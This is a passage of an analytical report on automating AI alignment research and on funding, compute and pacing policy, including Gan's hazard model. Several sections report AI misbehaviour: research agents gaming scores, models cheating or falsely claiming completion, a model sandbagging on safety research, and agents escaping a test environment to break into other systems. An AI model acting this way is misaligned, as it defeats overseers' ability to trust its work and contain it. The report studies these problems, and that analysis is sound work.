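The 0.97 overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit unlimited attempts and adjust their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on two kinds of task they had not practised on, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened coding performance.

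The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, and found no clear improvement. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method that had scored only 0.78. The best method may therefore never have been tested at full scale. The researchers think they may have set up the trial badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas often exploited quirks of particular models and data.

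Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas. When the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, vague starting point, the group explored more widely and scored much higher. Without these starting points, the agents still scored almost three times as high as the humans, but their ideas soon converged, a weakness they shared with Scherer's teams under one director.

### From one problem to ten

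Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems in August. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying them on small models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

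The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests mattered, because when agents tried to improve their score on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips they trained on, while the researchers cost $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960.

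The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is encouraging for the plan of having each model help align the next. But Sonnet was trying to improve the same score that the researchers reported, and Anthropic says the ten failures are narrower than the ones it deals with in its products. The experiment also did not test whether the improvement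 would last through further training.

The agents sometimes cheated in both studies. In the April study, some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not expected the tricks the agents used. In the August study, a monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because the agent had re-run the same method hoping for a lucky score. The researchers excluded the flagged attempts, but a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

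Harder problems will also take longer to test. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs, but it can't finish a single three-day test. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. If so, alignment research could progress more slowly than research on AI's abilities, where feedback is quicker.

### Can theory filter out bad ideas?

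Resolution, the new non-profit with a $160 million grant, thinks theory can help people use large numbers of AI agents as researchers. Agents produce many more ideas than people can check. A mathematical argument can rule out some of them before anyone runs an experiment, and experiments can show that a theory relies on false assumptions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says theoretical work offers more ways to check a result than work aimed at raising a test score.

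Suppose 10% of the agents' ideas are good, and all of the good ideas but also 30% of the bad ones pass an experimental test. An idea that passes then has a 27% chance of being good. If it also passes a theoretical check that is equally accurate and has unrelated errors, the chance rises to 55%. If the same bad ideas pass both checks, the chance stays at 27%.

Frontier models are now good enough at mathematics to make this approach plausible. Resolution cites AI's solution of a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. But that problem was already clearly stated, whereas alignment researchers still have to decide what to prove. Resolution thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that the best human researchers are still better than AI at this kind of judgement. It therefore plans to have experienced people direct the agents.

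A proof could also be correct without applying to a real model. Resolution wants to prove that certain methods, given enough training and data, make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. Mathematicians have proved such results for some simpler learning systems, but not for the neural networks behind today's AI. Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. Its theories are, by its own description, "toy", so it still needs experiments. It is also not confident that automation will work in time.

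### Errors that reviewers can't catch

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even an honest AI could produce research that is convincing and dangerously wrong. They worry most about questions that have no clear test and that people tend to misjudge, such as how much a set of experiments shows about the safety of the next model.

Human researchers make mistakes on these questions too, but AI's mistakes may be harder to catch. Training rewards an agent for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. An agent may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. For example, it might store a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers will also have less time for each result as agents produce more of them. Eventually, a method for controlling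 superintelligence might depend on an argument that no person can follow.

Correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers run ten studies to check, each of which would miss such a goal half the time. If the studies are independent and all find nothing, the chance that the model has such a goal falls to 0.1%. But suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and none of them could detect the goal if it is. Finding nothing in all ten then lowers the chance only to 17%, and a thousand more studies that share the assumption would hardly lower it further.

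Agents make this problem worse if they share the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Asking one of them to select the most important studies does not solve it, because people then have to trust that agent's judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect such errors, but they do not measure how often reviewers miss them. Their evidence comes mostly from errors that people have caught. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Chen and colleagues reply that their agents' work was less prone to this problem because a test, rather than a fallible person, decided whether a method worked. This is a fair defence of their experiment, but people still had to decide whether the tests measured the right things.

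Developers have two main ways to make agents more reliable at this kind of judgement. They can train them on similar questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. They can also split a hard question into parts that people can judge more easily. For instance, two AI systems can debate the question until they reach the point on which they disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think both approaches need more research. Splitting a question is especially difficult when its parts share hidden assumptions, because someone still has to combine the answers. Two of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are now on Resolution's founding team, so they evidently think the problem is worth working on.

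Sabotage would make matters worse, but the paper deliberately leaves it out. According to Transformer, OpenAI admitted in September that if GPT-6 Astra secretly held back its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it". frmsaul reports that OpenAI has since caught Astra holding back on safety research tasks. A funder could therefore pay for a lot of AI labour without getting the model's best work.

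### What compute can speed up now

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, developing concepts, and the practical work of making a particular model safer. Agents are best suited to experiments, which need much the same skills as research on AI's abilities. Companies are already developing those skills, so Cotton-Barratt sees little need for a safety funder to speed this up. Better measures of alignment are a higher priority, because they would give the agents a useful target.

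Designing those measures is closer to conceptual work, where it is hard to tell whether anyone has made progress. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He notes that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary experimental science, but that conceptual research often has no better test than "humans think about it".

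More compute can therefore already speed up searching for training methods, creating test scenarios, monitoring models and proving clearly stated theorems. People still have to choose which failures to measure, decide whether a method will work on more capable models, and weigh the evidence before a release. Handing experiments to AI agents gives them more time for this, though they will spend some of it checking the agents' results.

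By Amdahl's law, the work people still have to do limits how much time extra agents can save. More capable agents might take over some of that work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the general point that AI could develop better research judgement as well as supply more researchers.

A funder can test how close agents are to taking over this work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes from a finished research project too recent to be in its training data, and comparing its next steps with what the human researchers did. They also propose planting errors in a collection of papers and counting how many a team of people and AI finds. Both tests have known answers, so a funder could use them to find where human judgement is still necessary before anyone relies on an agent to decide whether a dangerous model is safe.

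## Would an emergency alignment programme need money, compute or time most?

An emergency alignment programme would need both compute and time, because neither would help much without the other. Money matters less, because funders are already offering it faster than the field can hire experienced people, and it can't buy access to the AI companies' unreleased models or make those companies wait. How much extra compute and time would reduce the danger depends on how productive alignment research is, which nobody has measured.

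### What the emergency proposals would buy

In May 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond called for an emergency programme in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. Officials would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The government would build secure data centres with no connection to outside networks, and companies would have to train and test their riskiest models there. Outside scientists would get access to large models to study their internal workings.

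Hammond also wanted the government to train models far beyond what companies could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous. Researchers could then study problems such as deception years before those models reached the market. He thought several billion dollars would pay for this. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, so $5 billion would have covered 25 runs of that size. But AI companies now spend roughly $250 billion a year or more, so $5 billion is about a week of their spending. A government with Hammond's budget could no longer get ahead of them, though it could still pay for secure facilities and outside access. Training such models early would also create the danger sooner. Hammond accepted that risk because he preferred to discover the problems under controlled conditions.

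Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, proposed a Manhattan Project for alignment in *How Trump can make AI safe* (Las Vegas Review-Journal). He wanted the government to spend much more on many neglected approaches at once, but gave no budget. This would help only if the approaches didn't share a flaw and the government could tell which had worked.

The American plans of 2026 are more modest. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorise funding for it, which would only permit later spending (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By September, Congress had dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published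 23 recommendations, including drafting guidelines with China on rapid gains in AI capability and preparing ways to verify compliance.

Past crash programmes mostly succeeded when enough of the science was already known when they began and they aimed for a result anyone could recognise. The table applies these two conditions to the main things the proposals would pay for, and its entries are judgements.

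| What the money would pay for | Proposed by | Enough science known | Success easy to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure data centres | Hammond | Yes | Mostly |
| Access to large models for outside scientists | Hammond | Yes | Yes |
| A federal office for AI standards | House committee | Partly | Partly |
| Ways to verify an agreement on AI | Institute for Progress | Mostly | Mostly |
| Many unconventional alignment methods | Rosenblatt | No | No |

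A crash programme could therefore build useful facilities quickly and still not find a way to control very capable AI, much as the Human Brain Project produced good tools but did not simulate a brain. The other conditions are mixed. Only a few companies would have to adopt a successful method, which is almost as convenient as having a single buyer, but experienced alignment researchers are scarce.

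### The case for buying time

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed this aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

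A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

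In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest case for using extra time on research. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, which can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time to align and safeguard models and let outside evaluators check them, while training continued.

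In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he thinks alignment research could use a year or two. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies.

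*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, it still matters how long they have to do it.

### Four ways to slow AI development

In August, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The table summarises them.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
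|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes before AI is very dangerous |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
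| Limit on risk | Each company's activities carry less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors could be wrong, or give in to political or company pressure |

The group thinks a limit on risk would work best if assessors were competent and independent. A company that found a safer way to build a model could then move faster, while one that caught its model misbehaving would have to withdraw it or slow down. Such a system would take longer to prepare, so the group would start with simpler rules. It recommends slowing development sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

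Reserving a minimum share of companies' compute for alignment research could provide far more resources than alignment funders do. If companies spend $250 billion a year, 5% of that is $12.5 billion, about seven times what the main AI safety funders were expected to give in 2026. The real increase would be smaller, because companies already do some safety research and not all of their spending goes on compute.

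### Objections to slowing down

The main objection to pausing AI development is that a rival would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would take about a year to overtake it if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could therefore gain about a year by pausing alone. An international agreement could provide several years or even decades, but would take longer to arrange.

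The group replies that America could speed up again if China got too close. It also thinks a slowdown might lengthen America's lead if companies used it to improve security, because Chinese spies could otherwise steal very capable models soon after the companies built them. This is plausible, but a slowdown without better security could shorten the lead.

Hammond opposes a pause because he thinks AI more capable than people is coming whether or not anyone tries to stop it. He points out that the Manhattan Project aimed to master atomic weapons rather than delay them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that safer AI need not arrive later. It recommends that governments avoid regulating too much now while building the capacity to regulate well if necessary. This is compatible with the employees' letter, whose signatories also wanted to prepare.

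Amodei rejects stopping AI, partly because authoritarian governments might then build it first. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so many people could die because of a delay. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that even his narrower proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to competitors, so voluntary delays are likely to be short.

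### How time and compute work together

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines these arguments in a mathematical model of a company that divides its compute among customers, research on making AI more capable, and safety research. The main scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. Customers get 45% of the compute, capability research 50% and safety research 5%, and total compute doubles every six months.

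Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which humans would irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not already lost it. A month of safety research at the usual 5% share cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, so halving the hazard takes about eight months.

More compute speeds this up, but with strongly diminishing returns. If safety research gets a share s of the compute, the model makes it this many times as fast as usual:

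½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of compute. Giving safety research all the compute, 20 times its usual share, therefore makes it only 2.7 times as fast, so each halving takes 2.94 months.

A regulator wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which is about a 5% chance of catastrophe each month across three companies. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Development can therefore take at most 18 + 12 = 30 months.

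Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the limit. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen in just under eleven days on average. Reducing the hazard to the limit takes 5.84 halvings (2^5.84 ≈ 57). At 2.94 months each, they take 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 available.

But 17.2 months is a minimum, because a company that spends all its compute on safety has none left to develop the model. The figure also leaves out the danger of training each new, stronger model. At full pace, training is as dangerous as running the current model, which doubles the total danger, so the company needs one more halving, or 6.84 in all.

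The next table uses Gan's equations to compare extra compute with extra time. A result above 1 in the last column means the company breaks the limit.

| Policy | Halvings by the end | Final hazard as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of compute for safety, no delay | 2.2 | 24 |
| 50% for safety and none for customers, no delay | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 5% for safety, 12 months' delay | 3.7 | 8.7 |
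| All spare compute for safety, 12 months' delay | 9.9 | 0.12 |

A company with both ten times the compute and an extra year finishes well within the limit, but either one alone is not enough. If the company put only 5% of its compute into safety, it would need 55 months, a delay of just over three years. America probably could not wait that long without an agreement with China.

### Why learning first costs less than it seems

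In the last policy, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then develops its models exactly as it would have a year earlier. Because its compute quadruples during that year, the original plan then takes a much smaller share of the total.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and would normally use 50 for capability research. If it delays that research by a year, it will have 400 units. The planned 50 units will then be 12.5% of its compute, so it can follow the original plan and give the other 87.5% to safety research. Both shares stay the same as its compute grows, and each new level of capability arrives exactly a year late.

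This policy can keep both of the regulator's promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. At the main scenario's productivity, it falls to 2%, compared with 75% for full-speed development.

Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, but that average understates a serious problem, because they get nothing for the first 30 months. A real company would lose its revenue and probably many of its investors, so it might not be able to keep doubling its compute every six months. Gan assumes that compute grows regardless, but the policy depends on that growth to make later development cheap.

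A company can keep serving customers if safety research is more productive. At the main scenario's productivity, the version of the policy that reduces services least starts with 7.5 months of pure safety research, then gives customers 38.9% of the compute. It reduces services over five years by only 4.1% and carries an 8% risk. Customers would still lose about half the value of their services over the first two years, so a government would probably have to support the companies or make rivals accept the same rule.

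### What if safety research is half as productive?

If safety research is half as productive, each halving of the hazard takes 5.9 months, even with all the compute. The minimum time rises from 17.2 months to 34.4, and no policy can meet the limits on both delay and hazard. The regulator would have to allow a delay of at least 16.4 months or raise the hazard limit by about two-thirds. Even then, the change might not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the model.

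No policy works if productivity is below 0.57 times the assumed level. The policy of learning first works at 0.69 times that level or higher, and nobody has shown whether another policy would work between the two.

Slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, Gan's version of the minimum compute shares would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because people would use dangerous models for longer without learning how to make them safer.

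The assumed productivity comes from an example rather than a measurement. In that example, the AI Futures Project put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% at full speed and about 40% with good regulation. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce that drop. A large benefit from a year's delay is therefore built into the model, so its results are not evidence for that benefit. The 18 months of development and the year's lead over China are also the AI Futures Project's judgements.

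A commenter on *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed, with "very low confidence", that a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk from around 40% to 20%. That is a 56% reduction in total hazard, close to the 63% in the AI Futures Project's example, though neither guess comes from data.

Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models applies fully to later ones. If half of it became useless as AI improved, learning first would fail even at the productivity assumed in the main scenario. This worry is realistic because one of the best methods that Anthropic's AI agents found on small models brought no clear improvement on a full-size one.

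Amodei thinks stronger models teach researchers more. Gan tested whether this would justify delaying a year-long pause in which safety research got 55% of the compute. Pausing immediately was best even if safety research became three times as productive by the end. Waiting about nine months was better only if half the early knowledge also became useless, and it cut the final risk only from 30% to 27%. A later pause protects fewer models, and the company runs a more dangerous model while it waits.

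Money could help most by paying for better evidence on how productive safety research is. If a regulator could show that the research was at least as productive as the main scenario assumes, the five-year cost to customers would fall from 13% to 4.1%. If the evidence showed that the research was half as productive, the regulator would know that a year was not enough.

### Does alignment money also speed up capability research?

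Some alignment research makes AI more capable. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer to use, but also a better research assistant. Rosenblatt counts this as an advantage and says the best alignment research improves capabilities. But if a programme advances alignment by six months and brings dangerous AI forward by two, it has gained only four months.

In the AI Futures Project's example of minimum compute shares, companies give 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety, which leaves 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research also produces capability gains equivalent to another 5% of compute, so a company in effect has twice as much compute for capability research as the rule intended. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario, capability research would go 41% faster than planned, but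 still at less than half its full speed.

The group would make companies publish the safety work. A company that used this compute to improve its models' abilities would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would also have less need to decide whether each project was really about safety, which is often unclear.

Publication also has drawbacks. Foreign developers could use any capability gains, and companies might keep their best code out of the research to protect it, which would make the results less relevant to their real models. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities. The government could raise the minimum towards 25% if the published work turned out to be mostly about safety.
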